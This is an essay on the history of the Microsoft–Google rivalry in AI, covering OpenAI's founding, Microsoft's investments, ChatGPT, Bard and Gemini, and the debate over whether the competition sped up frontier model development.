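# Microsoft, Google and the Pace of Frontier AI: When Competition Between Large Technology Firms Speeds Development Up and When It Slows It Down

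## The two companies and how each came to fear the other's AI

Microsoft and Google, two of the largest technology companies in the world, have sold rival search engines, email, office software and cloud computing for about twenty years. Artificial intelligence has become their most expensive rivalry. Each company has the money, computing power and researchers to affect how quickly the most capable AI systems improve, and executives at each have at times acted because they believed the other was getting ahead. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how this affected the pace of the field. Some think it made powerful systems arrive sooner, some think it changed little, and others think large companies with profits to protect tend to hold a new technology back.

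### Frontier models and what it takes to build one

A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as any in existence, and frontier development means building models more capable than any that exist. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers run a program that feeds the model text, compares its prediction of a missing or following word with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over billions of words. At the frontier, training requires thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, data centres that can power and connect them, and people who know how to keep such a run from failing, of whom there are few. Companies must pay for all this long before they have anything to sell, and the cost has grown as models have become larger. BERT-large, a Google language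 model of 2018, had 340 million parameters. GPT-3, which the laboratory OpenAI built two years later, had 175 billion, about five hundred times as many.

A company can train a strong model and keep it in-house, as Google did with the chatbots it had built by 2022, or it can launch a very popular product on a model that is a year or two old. So a rivalry could bring many AI products to market without advancing the frontier much, at least for a while.

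### Who had more to lose

Google made most of its money from advertising. In 2022 its parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $283 billion in its annual accounts. Advertising brought in $224 billion of that, including $162 billion from search and closely related services. Microsoft, by contrast, reported revenue of about $198 billion for the year to June 2022, mostly from Office, Windows, server software and its cloud platform Azure. Less than $12 billion came from search and news advertising, and its search engine, Bing, handled about 3% of the world's searches.

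Economists call a firm an incumbent when it already earns large profits in a market that a new technology could disturb. In search, Google was the incumbent and Microsoft was a small competitor. If people began asking a chatbot their questions and reading its answer instead of a page of links and advertisements, Google stood to lose its main income, while Microsoft stood to lose very little and might gain some of what Google lost. In office software, Microsoft was the incumbent, which may help explain why one of its executives was nervous about Gmail.

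A company's response to a rival depends on its threat perception, meaning its belief that the rival's progress endangers its profits or position. Such a belief can change the company's budget even if it is mistaken. Up to mid-2022, the story is largely one of such beliefs leading to others, and in nearly every case the company people feared was Google.

### A laboratory founded so that Google would not be first

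In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that equals or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Google already had a strong research group, Google Brain, and some outsiders thought the purchase concentrated too much of the field in one company.

One of them was Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that he doubted humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that if it couldn't, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." His email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, also suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit. Altman assumed that AI would arrive and addressed only who would build it first. He did not address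 the risk that a second laboratory would make it arrive sooner.

OpenAI opened as a nonprofit that December, and its founders kept comparing it with Google. Many of their messages became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), an unofficial copy of The Verge's running list of trial exhibits, describes dozens of them. While the founders were still choosing a name, Musk proposed "Freemind", to signal the opposite of DeepMind's approach. A year after the launch, he worried that DeepMind was moving very fast and that a nonprofit lacked urgency. By January 2018 he thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". In December 2018 he said that it had zero chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change in execution and resources, and that it needed billions of dollars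 a year.

Musk had his own reasons to argue this way. In 2017 he had demanded initial control of a for-profit OpenAI, and in early 2018 he wanted to merge it into Tesla, writing in an email quoted by Fortune (2024) that only Tesla "could even hope to hold a candle to Google." But Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the OpenAI founders who refused him control, told him in September 2017 that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In February 2018 an aide, Shivon Zilis, urged Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down, and he replied that he doubted he could do so meaningfully. If DeepMind could not be slowed, OpenAI had to keep up with it, which took capital. In its own account of the dispute, OpenAI writes that it came to see that it would have to change its structure to attract the money.

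Google, meanwhile, was unintentionally helping its rivals. In 2017 eight of its researchers published the transformer, a design for language models that processes all the words of a passage at once and calculates which words are relevant to each other. Engineers can split this parallel work across many chips, which made far larger models practical. OpenAI built its GPT series on the published design, starting in 2018.

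There is only weak evidence that people at Google worried about OpenAI in these years. Hassabis complained to Musk in January 2016 that publishing AI openly was "actually very dangerous", and a few months later Google's policy staff asked to speak with Brockman, apparently because they feared a public campaign against closed research. Neither event suggests that Google expected anyone to overtake it. Google itself became alarmed in the winter of 2022.

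### Before 2019, Microsoft worried about Amazon

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, noticed OpenAI on the day it launched and was bothered that Amazon Web Services, the leading cloud business, was among the donors. "Did we get called to participate?" he asked his staff, in a message that GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found among more than 200 documents from the Musk case.

Microsoft won OpenAI over in 2016 with a discount, charging it $10 million for $60 million worth of Azure computing, according to internal emails that PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the arrangement over three years, and OpenAI was on course to use up the computing in half that time. In August 2017 Altman asked for far more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, to train a system for the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander,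 a cloud executive, worked out that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million and called it a "non-starter".

The executives were still arguing about OpenAI the following January. Nadella remarked that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams or other customers, but he could not see what Microsoft learned from renting it machines. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" of an imminent breakthrough in AGI and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable chips. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and then produce something big that Microsoft's competitors would share. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) also describes the executives as unimpressed with the laboratory and anxious to keep it away from Amazon. Microsoft still declined, and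 OpenAI took the Dota project to Google's cloud.

At the start of 2018, Microsoft's leaders were worried about OpenAI, but the worry concerned cloud customers and was too weak to persuade them to commit $150 million. Eighteen months later, they agreed to spend $1 billion.

### The email of June 2019

The best evidence for what changed is an email that Scott sent to Nadella and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates on 12 June 2019. It became public in 2024 through a different lawsuit, the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. The exhibit, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), contains Scott's message and Nadella's reply of the same day.

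In the visible part, Scott began with the ambition that OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain shared. It impressed him because it was driving the design of all the infrastructure beneath the models, from data centres and chips to networks and programming tools. He had been highly dismissive of these laboratories while they were competing over game-playing systems, and he now called that a mistake. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate". Then he compared Microsoft's capacity to train models with Google's, and "got very, very worried".

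Scott's main example was BERT-large. Google had published the model's design, but Microsoft still took about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft began, so by Scott's count it had gained a year in which to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. Microsoft lacked the equipment and experience to train at that scale, much of which a company with its profits can buy.

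Scott also saw the gap in products. Google Search had just gained 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and he attributed the gain to BERT-like models. (Google did not announce that it used BERT in search until that October, so this was probably an inference, though a good one.) He also said that Gmail's sentence completion was getting "scarily good". Microsoft competed with Google in both search and email, and Scott believed the damage had already started.

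He wrote that Bing and the vision and speech teams had very smart people, but that the core deep-learning groups inside those teams were very small and their ambitions had been constrained. Even with more resources, they would still have to learn how to scale up. He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and wrote that the email explained "why I want us to do this" and also why Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. The email is better evidence of why Microsoft's leaders thought the deal worth doing than of when they decided to do it. Press accounts tend to treat the exchange as the cause. Confino (2024), in Fortune, writes that it would ultimately kick-start Microsoft's AI investment, and Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google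 envy* makes a similar claim in its title. That seems a little too strong, because Nadella wrote as though he already wanted the deal, and in April, two months earlier, Altman had been asking Musk to talk about a Microsoft investment.

Much of Scott's message is still secret. The court copy blacks out his opening, a passage running from the first page to the second, and all of the last two pages. He was also replying to something the exhibit does not include. The subject line is OpenAI, yet the readable text mentions it once and otherwise compares Microsoft with Google. It is not known what Scott expected OpenAI to supply, whether he considered other ways to catch up, or whether he raised Amazon again or the safety of the technology. He was also writing to persuade. Gates was unconvinced and, according to Nadella's later deposition, wanted Microsoft "to just do our own". Scott therefore had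 some reason to exaggerate the gap, although Nadella could check the six months spent on BERT.

### The first billion, and a new worry

A confidential memo from the same month fills in some of what the redactions hide. In it, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion for OpenAI. GeekWire described the memo when Scott testified in the Musk trial in May 2026. Scott told the board that Google led because of the training systems it had built in-house, and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" what Google had done. He wrote that catching up alone would be slow and risky because Microsoft lacked enough experienced people. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, a customer demanding enough to show Microsoft what it needed to build, as Google's own laboratories did for Google.

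The board agreed, and the companies announced the deal in July. Fortune (2019) reported that the money would go to OpenAI's new for-profit arm, that OpenAI would train and run its models on Azure, and that the two companies would develop supercomputers together.

Microsoft also had motives other than fear of Google. Hood expected Azure revenue to be worth far more than any return on the investment itself. Nadella said in his deposition that he and Scott had come to think OpenAI's research on transformers and large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Both motives are compatible with that fear, but they would have been reasons for a deal even if Google had made no progress. GeekWire notes that the documents filed with the court were a partial selection, chosen to support Musk's claims. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the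 jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge accepted that verdict, so the trial did not settle what the documents show.

Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built their first supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In October 2020 Altman told Musk that OpenAI could not match DeepMind without "many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft still looked like the funding source that demanded the least compromise.

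By then Microsoft's leaders had begun to worry about their partner as well. In April 2022, as the company prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in 1981, and much of the industry's profit then went to software. Nadella testified in 2026, GeekWire reported, that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

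That testimony doesn't settle whether fear of this kind sped up frontier development, slowed it down or made no difference. Some of the computing behind OpenAI's models was new, and Microsoft might not have built it if Scott had been less worried about Google. But Microsoft took some of it from its own researchers, who would presumably have used it to build something. Nadella also testified that no one else was willing to fund OpenAI. Yet Amazon and Google had both supplied it with computing before, and Altman's talk of the "least compromise" suggests that he saw other ways to raise the money, on worse terms.

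## What Microsoft and Google did from November 2022 to December 2023

Until the middle of 2022, other companies feared Google. By the end of that year, Google's managers were treating OpenAI's ChatGPT as an emergency. Most of what followed happened in public and has firm dates. The motives are harder to establish because the accounts of them come from executives who were launching a product or testifying in court, or from employees looking back two years later.

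### ChatGPT and the alarm at Google

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that it described as a research preview. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, an improved version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained earlier that year. The release therefore did little to advance the frontier, but it let anyone with a web browser see what a language model could do. Louis Bouchard, who writes about AI, says ChatGPT had a million users after five days and 100 million after two months, though the second figure was originally an analyst's estimate.

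Google had its own chatbots. The best known, LaMDA, dated from 2021, and since August 2022 Google had let small groups of outsiders try it on a few set tasks in an app called AI Test Kitchen. On 21 December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had redirected several teams to work on AI. Google did not announce this itself. In February, Fortune (2023) wrote that Google had been on a "code red" since ChatGPT's launch.

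In 2025, the magazine Wired published a more specific account of that winter, based on interviews with more than 50 current and former Google employees. Quartz, summarising the article, reported that Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge, said the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". The recollection fits the dates, since 100 days from the second week of December would have ended in the third week of March, about when the product opened to the public. But employees may exaggerate how far behind Google was now that it has caught up. Victor reported in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told staff on the project to work at "Bard speed", after the name of the new chatbot, which staff understood to mean much faster.

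### The investments came first

Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. It described the investment only as "multibillion dollar", and most press reports put it at $10 billion. ChatGPT's success can't have been the original reason for the deal, because Microsoft was already preparing to invest another $10 billion in April 2022, when Nadella wrote his email about IBM. The chatbot's success may still have changed the terms or led the companies to sign sooner.

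Microsoft also began work on an AI version of Bing before ChatGPT came out. In *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*, an interview with Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, Nadella said he first tried OpenAI's next model in the summer of 2022. He asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then into English, and decided that it would be a "game-changer" for search. He gave this account on the day he launched the product, when he had an incentive to show that he had recognized the technology's importance early. But the timing is plausible, because OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Microsoft later confirmed that the new Bing ran on GPT-4.

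On 3 February 2023 the Financial Times reported that Google had also invested in an AI laboratory, putting about $300 million into Anthropic in late 2022. Former OpenAI researchers had founded the company in 2021. It is unclear whether the talks began before ChatGPT's release, so the investment is weak evidence that Google was reacting to ChatGPT.

### Three days in February

On Monday 6 February Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot that used a small version of LaMDA. TechCentral reported that Google was opening it to "trusted testers" first and would offer it to the public "in the coming weeks". On Tuesday Microsoft held an event at its headquarters near Seattle and showed the new Bing, which wrote answers beside the usual links and included a chatbot that could search the web. Anyone with a desktop computer could try a few queries immediately but had to join a waiting list for more. On Wednesday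 Google held an event in Paris about AI features in search and maps.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, did not think it was a coincidence that Google's blog post and event fell on either side of Microsoft's launch. In *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, he also remarked that it would be nice to have an actual product from Google. His inference from the timing is fair, and it fits with Fortune (2023), which reported that the speed of Microsoft's release had caught Google off guard.

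Google's haste then led to an embarrassing mistake. In an advertisement for Bard, someone asked about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard's answer included the claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a European telescope in Chile had photographed one in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on the Wednesday, and Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% that day, which took about $100 billion off the company's market value.

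The mistake alone seems too small to explain the loss, though later accounts, including The Post's *Is Google dying or evolving?*, tend to blame it. Language models were already notorious for making things up, and Thompson found that the new Bing had invented an entire paragraph and attributed it to him. Investors had also just watched Microsoft launch a rival search engine and Google hold an event without a chatbot that the public could use. They may have been reacting to all of this at once, and the share price alone can't show how much each cause contributed. Whatever caused it, the loss must have made the threat look more real to Google's managers.

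### How Nadella explained the strategy

Nadella gave his reasons several times that week. On stage he said that "a race starts today". Thompson's longer transcript shows that he was talking about search, although the quote alone sounds as if it is about AI in general. In the same passage he promised new features every day and said that Microsoft would move fast, but he did not mention training larger models sooner.

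In his interview with Nadella, Patel asked whether head-on competition would spoil several years of relative calm between the two companies. Nadella said that he admired Google, which he called "the 800-pound gorilla" in search, and hoped it would want to come out and show that it could dance. He then added his other famous line, "And I want people to know that we made them dance."

The joke reflected a calculation about gross margin, the revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service. Microsoft's search business was already profitable and had very few users to lose, and each user it won from Google would add some margin. Nadella told Patel that Google, by contrast, had to protect "every user and all the gross margin". In a Financial Times report, republished by The Irish Times as *Microsoft targets Google’s search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023), he predicted that the margin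 on search was "going to drop forever" and said he would accept lower earnings from Microsoft's own searches for a chance to take some of Google's business. In Fortt Knox's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*, he said that he had never felt so "liberated".

His prediction rested on the cost of running a large model to answer each query, which takes far more computing than looking up a list of links. Microsoft's finance executives discussed this cost with investors on the afternoon of the launch (transcript published as *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call*, 2023). They valued each percentage point of the search-advertising market at $2 billion in revenue. Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, pointed out that Altman had spoken of a couple of cents per query and that people made about 10 billion searches a day. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial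 officer, replied that new users would still add to the company's margin at that cost.

On a rough calculation from Weiss's figures, search companies would pay an extra $73 billion a year if every search in the world cost two cents more. Microsoft, with Bing's 3% of searches, would pay a little over $2 billion, roughly the revenue from one point of market share. Google, which handled about 93%, would pay $68 billion, or more than two-fifths of its 2022 search revenue. This difference explains why Nadella thought he was risking so little. The calculation is a worst case, because neither company meant to answer every query with a large model and the cost of running the models soon fell. Google's search revenue rose to about $175 billion in 2023.

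He had also been on the losing side of such a change when Microsoft moved from selling server software to renting out computing. He told Patel that the new business had a quarter of the old one's margins and that the transition was "pretty harsh". Hood gave the investors another reason for moving quickly. She said a company with a small share of a market can keep experimenting and releasing new features. Microsoft had launched three AI products in the previous seven days, and she described the pace of releases as "clearly accelerating".

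### From GPT-4 to Gemini

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It was clearly more capable than the model behind ChatGPT, and for most of the year no other company released anything as good. On 21 March, Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain who had joined a waiting list. NDTV's *Google's AI Comeback* calls the launch hasty. That seems right about the product, since Bard still ran on a light version of a model Google had described two years earlier.

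Google took longer to build a better model. In April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind. In May it released PaLM 2, which improved Bard but did not match GPT-4, and told developers that the merged group was training a successor called Gemini. On 6 December it announced Gemini 1.0 in three sizes and added the middle one to Bard the same day. In Google's own tests, the largest, Gemini Ultra, beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 standard benchmarks, but the public could not use it until February 2024.

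### How long Google took to respond

The dates show roughly how quickly Google responded to its rivals. The table pairs events by subject, which does not prove that one caused the other.

| Rival's move | Google's move | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT released, 30 November 2022 | Bard announced, 6 February 2023 | 68 days |
| ChatGPT released, 30 November 2022 | Bard open to the public, 21 March 2023 | 16 weeks |
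| New Bing launched, 7 February 2023 | Bard open to the public, 21 March 2023 | 6 weeks |
| New Bing launched, 7 February 2023 | AI answers in search announced as an experiment, 10 May 2023 | 13 weeks |
| New Bing launched, 7 February 2023 | AI answers in ordinary US search results, May 2024 | 15 months |
| GPT-4 released, 14 March 2023 | Gemini 1.0 announced, 6 December 2023 | 9 months |
| GPT-4 released, 14 March 2023 | Gemini Ultra open to the public, 8 February 2024 | 11 months |

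Google could make an announcement within days, as it did around Microsoft's event, but it needed a few months to turn a model it already had into a public product. It took about a year from ChatGPT's release to produce a model that could compete with GPT-4, and a little longer to make that model available. Money and urgency can greatly shorten the work on a product. They speed up a frontier model less, because engineers have to test designs on smaller models before the long training run can start.

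Google took longest to make the change that could most directly affect its profits, which was adding AI answers to its search engine. Microsoft added them to Bing in February 2023. Google did not do the same for ordinary users until 2024, when it introduced AI Overviews, which uses a Gemini model to write a summary above the links. Google also had reasons other than money to be careful, since a mistake in Google Search reaches far more people than a mistake in Bing. But the delay fits Nadella's claim that Google had more to lose.

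These intervals probably overstate how much Google did in response. It had been training very large language models before ChatGPT existed, including PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that it described in April 2022. Google would have built a successor to PaLM anyway, so some of its work in the nine months between GPT-4 and Gemini was not a response, and nobody outside the company can say how much.

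### What executives said under oath

The US Justice Department had sued Google in 2020 for illegally protecting its monopoly in search. The case had little to do with chatbots at first, but several of the people in this account testified in it. According to the Justice Department, the first trial began in September 2023 and lasted nine weeks.

When Nadella testified on 2 October, eight months after the launch of the new Bing, he described his earlier talk about upending search as "the exuberance of someone who has like 3% share" and hopes for 3.5%, as quoted in Axios' *Microsoft CEO decries "vicious cycle" of Google search dominance* (2023). He now feared that AI would strengthen Google. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Microsoft CEO tells of power of Google* reported that publishers were telling him Google would pay them for exclusive use of their content and Microsoft would have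 to match the offer.

Nadella wanted Google to look vulnerable in February, when he was launching a product, and unbeatable in October, when he was testifying as a government witness. Bing's market share fits his October account better. Naishadham (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*, reported that ChatGPT had not helped Bing's share of the market. Oreskovic (2023), a technology journalist, called Bing "still a bit player" despite its new capabilities.

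Google, defending itself in court against accusations of monopoly, argued that ChatGPT and similar programs had increased competition. A company in that position benefits from having strong rivals and from not appearing to dominate the next technology. Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, reported that Google's executives played down its position in AI and told the court that the company had tried to be slow and cautious.

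Yet nobody at that trial testified that chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines. Judge Amit Mehta noted this two years later in his decision on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). By contrast, the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing put generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) "front and center". Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case".

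The silence in the 2023 testimony is hard to reconcile with a "code red" in 2022. Google's managers may have thought the danger was real but several years away, and acted early to prevent it. Or the press may have made an internal push sound more desperate than it was. The testimony doesn't show which explanation is right, partly because the lawyers mostly asked witnesses about the payments that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers.

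By 2025 there was some evidence that chatbots had hurt Google's search business, though less than one might expect. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he thought chatbots were the likely reason. He said that if any company could challenge Google to be Safari's default search engine, it would be a newer firm such as OpenAI or Perplexity rather than an established one. But Hsiao testified that Google tracked how many searches it was losing to its own chatbot and that the number was not significant. Google's searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews. People still rarely used chatbots for shopping and other commercial questions, which are the ones advertisers pay for.

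Google's chatbot was still well behind ChatGPT. Google estimated in March 2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 1.2 billion queries a day and the Gemini app, Bard's successor, about 140 million. Hsiao told the court that she had never seen fiercer competition in about twenty years in technology. She was probably sincere, but the claim was also useful to Google. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) reported that Google had escaped the harshest penalties because Judge Mehta thought that AI already threatened its business. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, although he also held that the government had not shown that Google used Chrome to break the law.

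The tone of the press changed soon afterwards. Bergen and Purnell (2025), in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*, described a company that had recovered from a slow start. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) gave Google's own count of 900 million regular Gemini users, more than double that of a year before. The same week, Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) still described Google as having "a vast empire it has to defend", which is close to what Nadella had said three years earlier. These articles are good evidence that Google caught up, but weaker evidence of what prompted it to act in December 2022, because a story about a company's recovery almost has to include an early shock.

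### Was Google reacting to Microsoft or to ChatGPT?

The order of events suggests that Google was reacting to ChatGPT more than to Microsoft. The New York Times reported Google's "code red" almost seven weeks before Microsoft launched the new Bing. On 1 February, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) already described Google as chasing OpenAI's product. Even on Microsoft's call with investors, a JPMorgan analyst asked about the coming "competitive responses to ChatGPT".

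The Post cites The Washington Post for the view that Microsoft's early move to put ChatGPT into Bing pushed Google to act. Google had time to see the move coming, since The Information, a technology news site, had reported the plan on 3 January 2023, five weeks before the launch. Most likely, ChatGPT led Google to build a public chatbot and Microsoft influenced which week Google announced it.

The threats to Google from OpenAI and Microsoft were linked. Microsoft had paid for much of the computing behind OpenAI's models. Google might have worried less about a popular chatbot from a small laboratory if that laboratory had not had a partner with a search engine, a browser and an operating system on more than a billion computers. Google's managers knew about the partnership in December 2022, but it is unclear from a reporter's phrase like "code red" how much of their alarm came from it.

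It is harder still to say what each company would have done without the other. Google was already letting outsiders try LaMDA, so it would probably have released a chatbot eventually, but what it had done by then doesn't show whether that would have taken months or years longer. Microsoft would have had less reason to rebuild Bing without Google's profits to aim at, though it might well have invested in OpenAI anyway to help its cloud business. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 three months before ChatGPT came out, so the events of that winter could not have sped up its training. Gemini is the first model of that class whose training they could have sped up.

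## The view that the rivalry sped up frontier development, and the reply that it changed little

By the spring of 2023, many people who worried about the dangers of AI believed that the contest between Microsoft and Google was making powerful systems arrive sooner. To say how much sooner, they had to estimate the counterfactual acceleration from that winter's events, which is how much earlier a capability arrives than it would have without them. Suppose a company releases a chatbot in March because its rival released one in November, and that it would otherwise have waited until September. The rival's release brought that product forward by six months. It may have brought the company's next frontier model forward by much less, or not at all if the people training the model carried on at the same speed.

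Every estimate of this kind is partly a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the event. In early 2023, two people who knew the field well publicly gave estimates and explained some of their reasoning. Their estimates differ by a factor of about five.

### Why a frightened company might speed up the field

The argument for acceleration starts with resources that a company has but isn't using for frontier development. In 2022 Google had the cash, chips and researchers to do far more with language models than it did. A start-up that wants to move faster has to find investors and hire staff, whereas Google mostly had to decide to use what it already had. Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's managers had redirected several teams. If managers at a company of Google's size respond to a threat this way, one popular product from a rival may persuade them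 to spend more on frontier development than years of requests from their own researchers would.

Investors can add to the pressure. In Fortune (2023), Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called Microsoft's planned investment in OpenAI "a smart poker move in this A.I. arms race". Managers whose shareholders think like Ives can more easily defend their AI spending, and may have to explain why they aren't spending more.

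The rivalry also gave more companies the money to compete. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic, so each laboratory had better-funded rivals whose releases it had to match. When several AI announcements came out in one week of March 2023, an interviewee told BuzzFeed News that the companies had heard about each other's plans and "all decided to jump on board at the same time".

BuzzFeed News reported that several Google employees had left to found AI start-ups, apparently because the company's caution frustrated them. A large company may not be able to hold a technology back for long if its best people can leave and find investors. An article in The Conversation described a flow of staff from Google to OpenAI and a surge of papers on large language models, probably at the expense of other kinds of AI research. It gave no figures, and some of those researchers would have switched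 to language models anyway.

The last part of the case is that a legislature can restrict a few small laboratories without much political trouble, but would find it harder to restrict the main business plans of two of the country's largest companies. Some people, however, expect such companies to welcome regulation that hurts their smaller rivals more than it hurts them.

In the strongest version of the argument, these effects reinforce one another. One company spends more and builds a better model, which alarms another company into hiring and spending more. A small initial push could then have a large result, which a calculation based only on the first round of spending would underestimate.

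### Hinton, the pause letter and other critics

The best-known person to blame the rivalry was Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI and who left Google in spring 2023 after ten years there. In an interview published on 1 May, he told The New York Times that until the previous year Google had looked after the technology properly and avoided releasing things that might do harm. He said that Microsoft had since threatened Google's main business by adding a chatbot to Bing, and that Google was hurrying to release the same kind of product. Hinton thought this competition might be impossible to stop.

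He was a good witness to Google's earlier caution because he had seen it from inside. But he was describing how quickly companies released products, and he did not estimate how much sooner the next frontier models would arrive. In the same interview, he said he consoled himself about his life's work by thinking that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. People who think the rivalry changed little argue similarly that somebody else would have made something like ChatGPT if OpenAI hadn't.

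In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, had published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and described the laboratories as caught in an out-of-control race. More than a thousand people signed it within days, including Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company that month. Musk had helped found OpenAI because he feared Google, and he was now responding to OpenAI by starting another competitor, which is a fair example of the race the letter described.

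Andrew Critch, a researcher who had worked on human extinction risk for about twelve years, signed the letter early. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he blamed Microsoft above all. He wanted regulators to ban it from deploying AI models at scale and from training large ones at all. After seeing Microsoft's recent behavior, he raised his estimate of the chance that a single out-of-control AI would cause human extinction from 10–15% to 15–25%. Yet he thought OpenAI had reduced the danger on balance, because products such as ChatGPT let the public see what AI could do and argue about it concretely.

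Other critics objected mainly to the pace of releases. A LessWrong post on the Bing launch, *OpenAI/Microsoft announce “next generation language model” integrated into Bing/Edge*, called Microsoft's attitude aggressive and aimed at racing with Google. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responded to OpenAI's argument that it should release AI gradually so that society can adjust. He wrote that this would require waiting for society to adapt to one system before releasing the next, but OpenAI had allowed only a few months between ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot and GPT-4. This is a serious complaint about products, but companies could have released the same models more slowly without delaying their training.

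### Habryka's estimate of eight to sixteen weeks

The most careful attempt to quantify the effect appears in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), published on 25 January 2023. In it, Christiano defends his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. OpenAI had used RLHF to make ChatGPT, and some safety researchers thought Christiano had therefore helped to speed up the technology he was trying to make safe.

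One of them was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum on which the post appeared. In the comments he guessed that ChatGPT should count as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He was writing before the new Bing came out, so this was partly a forecast. His figure is separate from the $10 billion that Microsoft was about to invest in OpenAI. He expected most of the extra money to come from Google's internal budgets and the rest of the industry.

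Christiano found the figure unreasonable, so Habryka set out his reasoning. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion. About $100 billion of this would go to start-ups and other new organisations, and companies like Google and Microsoft would spend the rest internally. He thought that the total could vary by about half from one year to another, or $100 billion to $250 billion. He guessed that about half of that variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded and how much attention AI was getting.

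Ten billion dollars is 20% of the lower figure and 8% of the higher one. Habryka thought a share of this size was about right for the most successful AI product in years, and that even 40% would not be crazy. In cases like this, a few successes tend to account for most of the effect, so people easily underestimate the largest one.

Habryka started with the $10 billion and asked what share of the variation it would represent, so the calculation checks that figure but is not its source. Another commenter doubted the starting total. He reasoned that if four big companies each invested $50 billion, with an average salary of $300,000 and two dollars of equipment for every dollar of pay, each would be hiring about 55,000 people for AI, when each employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people altogether. He thought $50 billion for all the large companies together was more likely. He admitted that his ratio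 of equipment to pay might be far too low, and it probably was for companies building data centres.

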